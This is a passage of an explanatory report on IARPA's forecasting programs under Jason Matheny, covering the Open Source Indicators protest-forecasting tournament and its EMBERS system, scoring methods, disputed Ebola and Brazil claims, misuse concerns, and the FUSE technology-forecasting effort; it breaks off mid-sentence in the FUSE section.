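# IARPA's forecasting programs under Jason Matheny: Open Source Indicators, FUSE and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

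## Matheny, IARPA and the case for avoiding technological surprise

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research that US intelligence agencies hope to use. It was created in 2006, opened in 2007, and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. It was modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's older research funder. *How IARPA’s Technologies Are Protecting the National Security of the United States* (Lloren, 2017) gives "avoid technological surprise" as one of IARPA's founding aims. Technological surprise means being caught unprepared by a technology, whether a rival's new capability or one's own in the wrong hands.

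Part of that work is forecasting, which IARPA calls anticipatory intelligence. The best-known program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from June 2010 to June 2015 and collected more than two million judgments on geopolitical questions from over 20,000 people. ODNI credits it with raising the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by more than half, and it became the template for later tournaments.

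Open Source Indicators (OSI) used computers to forecast protests, elections and disease outbreaks from public data such as news feeds and web searches. Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) searched papers and patents for emerging fields. Its companion, Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), crowdsourced forecasts of technical milestones. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) combined human judgment with statistical models.

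Jason Matheny, the official who connects these programs, joined IARPA as a program manager in 2009. He holds a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. He later headed IARPA's new Office for Anticipating Surprise and became the agency's director on August 3, 2015 (ODNI, 2015). He left in 2018. He then became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, led technology and national security policy at the White House, and took over the research organization RAND in July 2022, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Jason Matheny*. He still held the RAND post in April 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him welcoming new trustees.

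Matheny's role differed from program to program. IARPA's program sheet, *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, names him as program manager and gives the dates April 2012 to April 2015. He also managed ForeST. FUSE began under Dewey Murdick, whom IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* names as manager, but Matheny had taken it over by the time he became director. Seth Goldstein managed the HFC, which he presented to prospective bidders in February 2016 and launched in August 2017. Matheny was director on both occasions but had left by the time the research ended in May 2020.

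### How an IARPA program runs

IARPA employs no researchers of its own. Its programs start with managers, whom it hires for three to five years from universities, companies, laboratories or other parts of government, largely on the strength of a pitch. In the pitch, candidates must answer the Heilmeier questions, which George Heilmeier drew up when he ran DARPA. The version in IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers what the candidate is trying to do, how people do it now and where they fall short, what is new in the approach, what difference success would make, how long it will take, what it will cost, and what the "mid-term and final exams" are.

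The exams make an IARPA program a competition among teams. The manager publishes a call for proposals and picks several teams, which work on the same problem in parallel and are scored on the same metrics by a separate test and evaluation team. The scorer is usually a federally funded research and development center such as MITRE, a nonprofit whose government funding is steady enough that it can deliver bad news. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), the fullest interview he has given on the subject, Matheny calls such places "magnets for nerds who are honest to a fault". He includes RAND, which he was running at the time. A rule in IARPA's answers to bidders is better evidence of independence. It bars employees of these centers from competing for program contracts, so the scorers do not compete against the teams they evaluate.

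Matheny told Amber Corrin in 2015 that about a quarter of every program's budget went to test and evaluation. *Quantum Leaps*, a 2016 profile of the agency in Trajectory Magazine, put that share at around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which implies a total program budget of roughly $10 million a year. Managers could lose a program at any time. Matheny's predecessor as director, Peter Highnam, used to warn them against funding their "pet rocks".

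By 2017 IARPA was reviewing contracts every six months to decide whether to keep funding them, as Matheny explained in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He said agencies took over the results of 70 percent of the work, which he counted as success. He thought this rate was too high and that 50 percent would have shown IARPA was choosing hard enough problems. A year earlier he had estimated that about 20 percent of programs, and up to half of the separate research efforts, ended without a solution. These are round numbers from someone inside the agency, and the success rate may include tools that analysts later stopped using.

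Outsiders can check a good deal of this work because IARPA did most of it openly. Matheny says in the Statecraft interview that before each program, the agency weighed the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks. Among other things, it asked whether the right researchers had clearances and whether the problem needed many participants. A tournament that depends on academics and thousands of volunteers is poorly suited to classification.

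### Keeping score

Two kinds of forecast call for two kinds of score. Where the forecast is a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, added up over the possible outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability given to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an election taking place on time, and it does. The "yes" side contributes $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and the "no" side $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$, for a score of 0.08. A 50-50 forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens. Had the election slipped, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, so the penalty for confident error is steep. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Some authors count only the "yes" side of a yes/no question, which halves every figure.)

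The rule also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. If someone believes the chance is $p$ and states $f$, their expected score is $2[p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2]$, which is smallest when $f = p$.

A system that issues alerts ("a protest in this city on Thursday") can be scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that match a real event, and recall is the share of real events that an alert matched. Say a system sends 50 alerts in a month with 80 protests, and 40 of the alerts each match a different protest. Precision is 40/50, or 80%, and recall is 40/80, or 50%. Issuing alerts every day tends to raise recall but lower precision, while issuing them only when an event is nearly certain tends to do the reverse. IARPA scored OSI on both measures and on how far its warnings preceded the earliest news report.

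### Matheny's argument

Matheny's case for funding forecasting programs begins with Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, which tracked forecasts of world events for about twenty years and found that many did little better than chance. Decisions based on such judgments can be enormously costly. Matheny told Statecraft that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were "multi-trillion-dollar decisions", and he reckons that one percentage point of extra accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars. He finds it odd that nobody spends anything like that on improving judgment.

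Matheny did not claim to know which method would improve forecasts. IARPA therefore built a test bed for human crowds, machine-learning models and mixtures of the two, and compared their forecasts with what later happened. Methods got no credit for explaining past events. Matheny said in 2017 that his grantees were "not in the history-predicting business of most social scientists". He could cite some striking successes, including an OSI team's early notice of the 2014 Ebola outbreak and a forecast of Brazil's 2013 protests, but the test bed was meant to judge each method on its whole record, including its misses.

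Matheny had a reason for his hunch that combining many people's judgments would improve forecasts. Each judgment can be modeled as the truth plus a random error and a systematic bias. Averaging shrinks the random part. If $n$ errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their average is $1/n$ of the original. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everybody shares, so Matheny adds that the judgments should come from people with different information and ways of thinking, whose biases may cancel out. An agency whose analysts all read the same cables would gain less from averaging than the formula implies.

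The last part of the case concerns the sponsor's own inventions, and here Matheny is critical of the agencies he admires. The Heilmeier questions do not ask whether somebody else would do the work anyway, or what a rival would do in response. Under his leadership IARPA therefore put further questions to proposed programs. In paraphrase:

1. How long would a major rival nation need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources al-Qaeda had in the 2000s need?
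2. If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it? Which advantages of being first would last?
3. How might foreign intelligence services misread the program, and what would lower that risk?
4. Can defensive capabilities come before the offensive ones, or at least alongside them?
5. Can the design make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
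6. Which red-team exercises (attempts by a friendly group to think and act as the enemy) would help to answer these questions, and whose opinion would carry weight?

Alongside the list, Matheny argues that a sponsor should assume at least a 10% chance that any given classified technology will be stolen. He bases this on the long historical record of thefts, and thinks guards, gates and sealed rooms make people in classified buildings overconfident. If a technology is worth $V$ when it stays secret and does net harm $L$ when it is stolen, then at a 10% risk developing it is worthwhile only if $0.9V > 0.1L$, meaning the harm is less than nine times the benefit. Most sensors and translation tools would easily meet this condition. A new pathogen or a self-spreading cyberweapon might not, and these are the cases he has in mind. He thinks the United States is more exposed to both than its competitors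 because it is more open, more networked and harder to vaccinate. Eaves (2017) lists biotechnology, cybertechnology and artificial intelligence as the three areas that worried him most. When the Computer History Museum asked him that year for a favorite piece of advice, he gave a rule from the literature on existential risk, to maximize the chance of an outcome that avoids catastrophe.

Several of the added questions require forecasts, such as how many years it will take a rival to get the technology or how likely theft is. By Matheny's own standard, someone should write down the answers and score them later, but he describes no such record. He also concedes that agencies of this type usually start programs without assigning anyone to work out how an enemy would respond, partly because people are reluctant to break what they have spent years building.

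### Whether better forecasts change decisions

The estimate of tens of billions in savings presumably comes from taking one percent of the cost of a $3 trillion war, which is $30 billion. That calculation works only if the one percent is a fall in the chance of making the wrong choice, which is different from a gain in forecast accuracy. A president who would go to war on either a 70% or a 69% forecast of success saves nothing by learning that 69% is the right figure. A forecast is useful when it changes whether someone acts, and a better average score over several hundred questions shows only loosely how often that would happen.

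The stakes are so large, though, that even a small effect on decisions could justify a forecasting tool. A tool costing $100 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a single $3 trillion mistake by one in 30,000. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, provided that forecasts have some effect on decisions. IARPA tended to assume that they do. "Accurate geopolitical forecasts are crucial to making informed, effective policy," Goldstein said in ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts*, but no tournament of the period tested the claim.

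Tournament questions also don't match those of policymakers, who want to know what will happen if they do one thing and not another, rather than just whether something will happen. At the National Security Council, Matheny would have loved a quick way to get crowd forecasts conditional on a proposed action. He recalls that people there made grave decisions while short of sleep and food, and that a coordinated intelligence estimate took months.

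Half of that wish is now within reach. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The first open problem on Alexander's list is whether AI forecasters can handle conditional questions.

### Why the agencies let crowd forecasting lapse

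Crowdsourced forecasting faced obstacles besides accuracy and price. By Matheny's account, thousands of analysts across the US agencies used crowdsourcing tools to make forecasts from about 2009 to 2019. The effort began at IARPA and spread from the bottom up. The most enthusiastic users were people stuck on a hard question who wanted to see whether colleagues' estimates of the chance of conflict in Kashmir, for example, were rising, and on what evidence. In 2023 he knew of no similar effort still running in the United States.

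Asked why institutions neglect crowd forecasting platforms, Matheny first said he had no good answer. He then offered the economist Robin Hanson's cynical explanation that leaders care more about protecting their standing than about accuracy, and that a crowd whose forecasts are scored threatens their standing. "Having your homework graded is uncomfortable," he said. Senior officials prefer to discuss a question around a table, which he considers one of the worst ways to reach a judgment. A crowd platform fades without a protector at the top and its own budget, because middle managers have little reason to maintain it.

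Britain's intelligence community has a platform called Cosmic Bazaar, which IARPA's effort inspired and which Matheny says working analysts love. If the threat to managers' status were the whole explanation, the British platform should have failed too, since British managers presumably dislike being graded as much as American managers do. Protection and money seem more likely to explain the difference, but the evidence is limited to two countries and the account of Matheny, a founder of the American effort.

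IARPA took an interest in who used its products. It asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to study how federal agencies used technology forecasts and might use them in future. The resulting report was Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016), *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*. IARPA also began using crowds to rate research proposals.

In a 2023 podcast with Miah Hammond-Errey, Matheny was still recommending internal prediction markets so that analysts could see where they disagree and why. Crowd forecasting also continued outside the agencies on Foretell, a public platform run by CSET. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a program meant to support US policymakers, as Russell (2022) announced in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. The announcement is now on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's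 website.

IARPA has moved further from forecasting. Its web page *Anticipatory Intelligence*, archived in 2020, lists nine forecasting and related programs as past research and only two as current, one on counterfactual reasoning and one on hidden sabotage in AI systems. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced deep staff cuts at ODNI and a budget reduction of more than $700 million a year, the Marshall Independent reported in *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over 700 million* (2025). The cuts closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range *Global Trends* report every four years. ODNI accused the group of pushing a political agenda, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*.

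IARPA survived, and Russell Miller has directed it since December 2025. Its *Leadership* page lists heads for two research offices, analysis and collection, but none for anticipating surprise. Miller's priorities are sensing, applied AI, microelectronics, commercial space and open-source intelligence, and he emphasizes fast delivery. In April the agency announced five programs meant to extract information from imagery, circuit designs, language and video (IARPA, 2026). In July it opened an online marketplace to bring companies' products to the intelligence agencies (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*).

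## Live forecasts scored against the news: Open Source Indicators

Open Source Indicators (OSI) set out to "beat the news" by warning of events before newspapers reported them. IARPA called for proposals in August 2011 and chose three teams, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and Virginia Tech, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators* page. They started in Latin America because, Matheny explained in AFCEA's *Open Source Intelligence Offers Crystal Ball Capability*, the region had taken up social media early, which left plenty of past data to train on, and had enough newspapers to establish whether a protest had happened.

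Virginia Tech's system, EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates), won the tournament in March 2014, according to the university's leaflet *EMBERS*. A surrogate is a public trace that mirrors or precedes an event, such as a wave of canceled restaurant bookings at the start of a flu outbreak. The contract was worth up to $13.36 million over three years (Virginia Tech, *Researchers study new ways to forecast critical societal events*, 2012).

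From November 2012, EMBERS emailed IARPA and MITRE about 40 alerts a day covering ten countries, without human review. MITRE's analysts read the newspapers of record and compiled a monthly list of protests, the Gold Standard Report, without the forecasters' involvement. Relying on newspapers weakened the test, because a correct alert counted as a false alarm if no paper covered the protest.

### How EMBERS produced an alert

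Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, describe a pipeline with four stages. The first, ingestion, collected about 15 gigabytes a day of tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates and other data. In the second, enrichment, software identified the language of each message and the people and organizations in it, converted words such as "tomorrow" into calendar dates, and determined which place the message was about. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and those came disproportionately from richer people with smartphones, so for the rest the software relied on user profiles and place names in the text.

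In the modeling stage, five models ran side by side:

- The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The volume-based model was a regression on daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor, and events from two machine-coded news databases, ICEWS and GDELT. A technique called LASSO dropped the inputs that added little.
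- Dynamic query expansion started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, added the most distinctive other words in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list settled. In Venezuela in 2014 it turned up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which few people would have put on a fixed list.
- The cascades model traced chains of tweets on one topic as they passed quickly from users to their followers, and used the size and duration of the chains to forecast protests for the next day. Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, applied it to Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela.
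- The baseline model used no current signals at all. If a combination of place, cause, group and weekday had appeared at least twice in the last three months of the Gold Standard Report, the model forecast another one, two weeks ahead.

The selection stage merged duplicates, filled in missing details from past events, moved implausible forecasts to a likelier city nearby, and suppressed alerts predicted to score badly. Users could loosen or tighten this last filter. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that some analysts wanted many alerts to sift through, while others, who followed one country or were testing one hypothesis, wanted a few reliable ones. The team published no comparison of analysts working with and without EMBERS, so its results can't show whether the alerts improved anyone's judgment. IARPA adopted a randomized design only in a later program.

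### Scoring an alert

Each alert gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the cause, whether there would be violence, and a probability. Its quality score ran from 0 to 4:

$$\text{Quality} = \text{date} + \text{location} + \text{event type} + \text{population}$$

The date score is $1 - \min(d, 7)/7$, where $d$ is the number of days between the predicted and actual dates. For location, a forecast earns a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. For event type, it earns a third for forecasting unrest at all, a third for the right cause and a third for correctly predicting whether there would be violence. For population, it earns a full point if correct and zero otherwise.

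Suppose EMBERS forecasts that teachers will protest peacefully over wages on March 10 in Curitiba, in the Brazilian state of Paraná. Teachers instead protest over wages on March 8 in Matinhos, also in Paraná, and the protest turns violent. The date scores 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, the location 0.67, the event type 0.67 and the population 1, for a total of 3.05. That is close to the average of 3.1 that EMBERS's matched alerts scored after two years.

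The scorers also had to decide which alert belonged to which protest. An alert could be matched to a protest if both concerned the same country, the predicted and actual dates were within seven days of each other, and the alert came before the newspaper report. An algorithm then paired alerts with protests one to one to maximize total quality. This favors the forecaster, because it can match an earlier alert to a later protest and a later alert to an earlier protest. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues prohibited such crossings, quality fell, but EMBERS still outperformed a base-rate model.

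These rules make high precision and recall easier to achieve than they sound. In a country with a hundred protests a month, an alert with the wrong city and the wrong cause would usually still match a protest, as long as alerts did not outnumber protests. Both measures therefore depend heavily on issuing roughly the right number of alerts for each country at roughly the right time. An optional stricter rule also required the alert's location to be within 300 km of the protest, but Muthiah and colleagues do not state whether their headline figures used it.

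Lead time ran from the alert to the newspaper report, not to the event itself. If a protest took place on Monday, EMBERS sent an alert on Tuesday and the paper reported it on Wednesday, the alert counted as a day early, even though the protest was over. The average lead was more than a week, so few alerts can have come after the event. But organizers often announce big marches weeks ahead, which is why the team found lead time the easiest target to meet, and the baseline model sent all its alerts two weeks early.

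### Results

IARPA's targets rose each year. Muthiah and colleagues give these figures, with the target first and the result second:

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Quality (0 to 4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
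| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

In the end, EMBERS beat three targets and narrowly missed those for recall and quality. It missed the quality target every year, and quality best reflects whether an alert described the right protest.

The probability score is less impressive than it looks. It is one minus the Brier score, $1-(o-p)^2$, so higher is better. Giving every alert a probability of 50% would have scored 0.75 and passed the target in each of the first two years. At month 36, 87% of alerts matched, and giving every alert that probability would have scored about 0.89, slightly more than EMBERS did. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often, so the probabilities contained some information, but the average score doesn't show that they did better than a single fixed probability.

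The fairer comparison is with a base-rate model that issued alerts at the rate of the previous three months. EMBERS produced almost twice as many perfect 4.0 alerts as the base-rate model in 2013. Its average quality score was about 0.4 points higher under the lenient matching rules and one point higher under the 300 km rule. In quiet months the two performed about equally well. In one month for which Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the five models, the base-rate model averaged 3.0 and none of the others did better.

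The case for EMBERS therefore depends on how it did in unusual months. The team used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, group and cause, and classed a count as surprising if it was more than five standard deviations from the estimate. This identified 13 episodes between May 2013 and October 2014, including the Venezuelan student protests and the Mexican demonstrations over 43 missing students. EMBERS had consistently higher recall on these than the base-rate model. This was an easy model to beat, because projecting the last three months forward gives too low a number whenever protests jump. Recall was also measured over whole months, so EMBERS got credit for predicting protests that followed the first outbreak.

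The team then removed sources to see what each contributed. Without news and blogs, which supplied most of the early warnings, lead time fell by 55%, quality by 16% and recall by 14%, while precision rose by 35%. Without social media, recall fell by a third, but precision rose by 79%, lead time by 30% and quality by 8%. Social media caught protests that other sources missed but also generated many false alarms. Precision can rise by 79% only if it starts at 56% or lower, so this test must have used a looser setup than the one that produced the 87% in the table.

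Two of the worst misses came from how the software read dates. In March 2015 around a million Brazilians demanded President Dilma Rousseff's removal, and EMBERS detected the start of the protests but not their rapid growth. The team had recently switched to a date-recognition tool that lacked Portuguese, so it had translated the tool's Spanish rules. The translated rules could not interpret "catorze dias" (fourteen days), which severely impaired the planned-protest model. In Mexico, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest for December 1, 2014, the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration, but missed the cities and therefore the scale, because protesters had been writing the date as "#1Dmx".

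There is less public evidence for other kinds of event. IARPA reported an average lead time of six days for rare diseases, 85% accuracy for elections and 70% for flu cases. It gave no comparison forecast for either percentage, and always picking the front-runner in an election might be nearly as accurate.

### Brazil in 2013 and Ebola in 2014

Matheny told Harbert, in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, that OSI "accurately forecasted the Brazilian Spring", the mass protests of June 2013 that began over a rise in bus fares. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had also written that EMBERS forecast the "uptick and downtick" of the protests. Two years later, much the same team gave a more careful account. EMBERS captured the peak, the tenfold scale of the increase, the spread between cities and the involvement of the general population, but Muthiah and colleagues concede that it missed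 the onset.

About 68% of the alerts in that period came from the planned-protest model. Once the movement was under way, people announced marches on Facebook and Twitter and in the press, and EMBERS collected the announcements. For example, it sent an alert the day before some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the stadium in Fortaleza. Matheny's statement is fair if "the Brazilian Spring" means the weeks of protest after the first outbreak, but nobody got a warning that a fare increase was about to set off a national uprising.

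GDELT Project's *Early Warning for Epidemic Outbreaks* is more critical, arguing that compiling announced protests is "merely filtering". GDELT was both a rival to EMBERS and one of its data sources, but the description is accurate for most of the Brazilian alerts. Naren Ramakrishnan, who led EMBERS, also described it as a filter in PBS's *The Inevitability of Predicting the Future*. Filtering is still useful, because an embassy's security officer would want a reliable daily list of the next day's marches.

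Matheny's Ebola claim has a similar problem. He told Harbert that an OSI team was "the first to notify U.S. public health officials" about the West African outbreak, after software detected news reports of an unidentified hemorrhagic fever. The system was evidently HealthMap, a disease-tracking site at Children's Hospital Boston, whose co-founder John Brownstein was an EMBERS co-investigator. Brownstein told TIME that HealthMap had alerted key US agencies four days before the World Health Organization (WHO) announced the outbreak on March 23, 2014.

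Health officials already knew of the outbreak when HealthMap picked up its first signal on March 14, 2014. The first known patient had fallen ill on December 26, 2013, and a village health post raised an alarm on January 24, according to WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015). On March 13, Guinea's health ministry issued an alert and WHO's Africa office opened an emergency file, at that point suspecting Lassa fever. HealthMap's signal was a Guinean news site's report of "a strange fever", according to Scientific American's *Smart Machines Join Humans in Tracking Africa Ebola Outbreak*. In *Why Big Data Missed the Early Warning Signs of Ebola* (2014), Leetaru, a co-creator of GDELT, objected that this report only covered the government's own announcement, which state television had broadcast and the Chinese news agency Xinhua had already reported in French. He also complained that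 IARPA was using the episode as proof that OSI's methods worked.

Leetaru is right about the sequence and right that nobody forecast anything, but Matheny's claim was narrower and may well be true. GDELT flagged the Xinhua story on March 13 but could not fully process the French text, and it did not issue a formal alert until March 20, a day after HealthMap. ProMED-mail, a long-established bulletin for disease experts, first mentioned the outbreak on March 22, according to *Automated monitoring of tweets for early detection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic*. HealthMap was the first to alert US officials only if nobody in Guinea or at WHO had called Washington between March 13 and 19, which neither Matheny nor Brownstein addressed in these interviews.

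### The limits of forecasting unrest

Muthiah and colleagues sort unrest by whether its cause and its timing are known in advance:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing known | Planned events | Recurring events |
| Timing unknown | Spontaneous events | Black swans |

Unions, parties and student groups have to publicize planned events, so software can find them. Recurring events can be forecast with little more than a calendar. The team's example is the mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorships of Argentina and Chile, who gather in the same plaza on the same day of the week. Spontaneous events grow out of a familiar grievance when something such as a video of police brutality sets them off. The team lists predicting which of many possible triggers will do so as an unsolved problem. Black swans, such as the rapid rise of the Islamic State, may be impossible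 to forecast at the start, although a model could track their momentum afterwards.

A movement can shift from one cell of this grid to another. The EMBERS team calls the Brazilian Spring a classic spontaneous event, but most of the system's alerts about it concerned planned marches. EMBERS forecast planned and recurring protests well but was weak at predicting when a grievance would turn into a movement. A government trying to avoid surprise would benefit most from that warning, because it can read the announcements of later marches itself.

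### Misuse by governments

Protest forecasts are also useful to a police state. Dan Braha, a complexity scientist at the University of Massachusetts, told PBS that if Iran or China predicted a protest, "they can arrest people before it happens." IARPA's rules barred the teams from tracking individuals, except public figures such as politicians. David Mares, a political scientist on the EMBERS team, acknowledged that the team was still capable of it: "if we wanted to find Juanito in La Paz, we could."

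Muthiah and colleagues reply that governments can learn things from protests that they don't learn from elections and polls. Marching takes more effort and risk than answering a poll, so it reveals how much people care. A government that expects a protest can address the grievance early and spare everyone the disruption. The team wants democratic accountability as the safeguard, "not outlawing science". Even under a dictatorship, they argue, better information about what citizens want could encourage a negotiated transition like those in Brazil, Chile and Mexico.

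This works for a government that wants to respond to its citizens, but a repressive one could use the same alert to plan arrests, because it gives a date, a city and a social group. The team's sample alert for Caracas also listed "major players", including the opposition leader Leopoldo López. The paper gives no evidence that forecasts make bargaining more likely than arrests, though its argument about transitions depends on rulers choosing to bargain when they learn of discontent. Much of the information was already public, but EMBERS made it far easier to gather across a whole country.

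### Automated forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to OSI's live scoring is a contest to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflict. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) helps to run, invited outsiders to enter, and 13 teams submitted 23 models, according to PRIO. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one entry, explains that teams submitted their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) asked for a full probability distribution because a single number hides the small chance of a catastrophe. Death tolls vary enormously between countries. In the year to July 2025, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, and Ukraine alone had 57,166, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025).

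In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), both VIEWS and a newer neural network, HydraNet, clearly beat a forecast of no change for three types of violence, except on the Brier score, where the cautious no-change forecast remained competitive. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests forecasts six months ahead and judges that reliable prediction twelve months ahead is probably out of reach.

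Researchers still have trouble forecasting the start of a wave of protests. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports that two machine-learning models forecast the next day's protest activity well during the 2024 uprising, and that recent, visible state violence was the best predictor. The test was retrospective and covered an uprising that had already started, so it gives little evidence that the models could predict the next one. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), on roadblocks in Bolivia, examines how much press reports add to a model that already accounts for seasonal patterns, and reports finding no earlier system that had measured this. General-purpose AI forecasters now rival the best humans at answering questions they are given, but EMBERS had to generate its own predictions of where and when a protest would happen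 and who would take part.

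## Forecasting science and technology: FUSE and ForeST

IARPA could score OSI on events as they happened, because a forecast of a protest on Thursday can be checked by Friday. A technology may take decades to mature, which is too long for a five-year program, so FUSE relied heavily on backtests. Researchers gave their software the literature up to a past year and compared its output with what came next. In FUSE's companion, ForeST, a crowd answered questions about future milestones, and the questions were settled once the outcomes were known.

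### Traces in papers and patents

FUSE rested on the hypothesis that technical emergence, the process by which a new idea or capability arises, matures and comes into use, leaves detectable traces in papers and patents. Murdick (2010), in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, gave bidders the example of DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. The inventors applied for a patent in 1989 and published in *Science* in 1991. Federal grants followed in 1992 and a commercial chip in 1994. Papers on microarrays then spread from biochemistry into cancer research, pharmacology and computer science.

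IARPA wanted a system that could process the full text of papers and patents in English and at least two other languages, nominate emerging technical areas, and show an analyst the evidence for each nomination. It hired teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International, according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011).

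Reviewing a single field by hand took months. Murdick wanted software that could process a month of new publications across every field within 24 hours and rank the results. Experts would then judge whether the top nominations were "High Priority for Review", which the slides define as "worth looking at". The planned targets were for more than 60% of top nominations to earn that rating halfway through the second phase, 80% at its end, and 70% in a final phase on technologies that draw on several unrelated fields. This measure suits a tool that sorts an analyst's reading, but it is a weak test of foresight because a topic can be worth looking at and still never become important.

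The plan changed during the program. A later program page, IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, mentions only English and Chinese, describes a system that nominates technical terms instead of groups of documents, and no longer lists BAE. FUSE also adopted a term's prominence three years later as a key criterion, according to *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, by Porter, Garner and colleagues, some of whom took part in the program. Prominence is much easier to measure than expert opinion, but it reflects how much people write about a technology, which can differ from how well it works.

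### Three systems and their tests

BAE's system, ARBITER, was based on a theory of why fields survive. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues (2013), in *ARBITER*, treat a field as a network of people, funders, institutions, documents and terms, and call the network robust if it can lose a crucial member and keep working. A field with twenty funders in ten countries will probably survive losing a grant that could end a field with one laboratory and one funder. Mature fields are robust too, so ARBITER defined emergence as growth in robustness.

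The software extracted features from the text, such as who paid for the work or whether a passage described a practical use. It combined these into indicators, such as the diversity of funders, then combined those into broader characteristics, such as novelty, resilience and industrial involvement. For tissue engineering, it found a small new community in the early 1980s, significant patenting from 1986, the fastest growth in 2001–2005 and a mature field after that.

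The team tested its indicators against expert judgments of eight technologies in each of six five-year periods between 1981 and 2010. For each period, experts judged whether a technology had a community of practice, whether anyone had demonstrated a practical application, and whether scientists were debating the idea. The team then ranked the indicators by how much information each carried about the experts' answers. Babko-Malaya and colleagues report no overall accuracy, and the test was small, with 48 judgments per question, all about the same eight technologies. Because the list of candidate indicators was long, some would match the experts' answers by chance. The questions tested how well the indicators described what was happening in each period, and the team left prediction to the next phase.

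SRI's system, Copernicus, faced a similar yes-or-no test. Alexander (2013), in *A Reasoning-based Framework for the Computation of Technical Emergence*, gives a sample result for one indicator, in which 46% of concepts known not to have emerged scored 2.2 or less, compared with 15% of those that had. Discarding everything at or below 2.2 would keep 85% of the emerging concepts but also 54% of the others. That is a poor filter if emergence is rare. If 100 of 10,000 concepts were emerging, it would pass 85 of them along with about 5,350 false ones. Copernicus combined several indicators to do better, but these figures show why Murdick's 80% target was so demanding.

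Columbia's team published a much larger test, *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016). It used literature up to 2003 to predict how prominent each of 5,923 terms, such as "microRNA", would be in each year from 2004 to 2007. The team had 3.8 million full-text articles from the publisher Elsevier and 48 million bibliographic records.

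For each term, the software collected every paper with the term in its title or abstract and computed two groups of features. The metadata features counted papers, authors and institutions and described citation and coauthorship networks. The full-text features covered the genes, algorithms and other things the papers mentioned, who funded the work, and the role of each sentence that contained the term. The team expected a new idea to appear first in statements of a paper's aims, then in comparisons with rival ideas, and eventually in background sections, once researchers took it for granted. Logistic regression combined the features, and the trends in some of them, into a predicted score between 0 and 1.

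IARPA defined the score to be predicted as relative growth:

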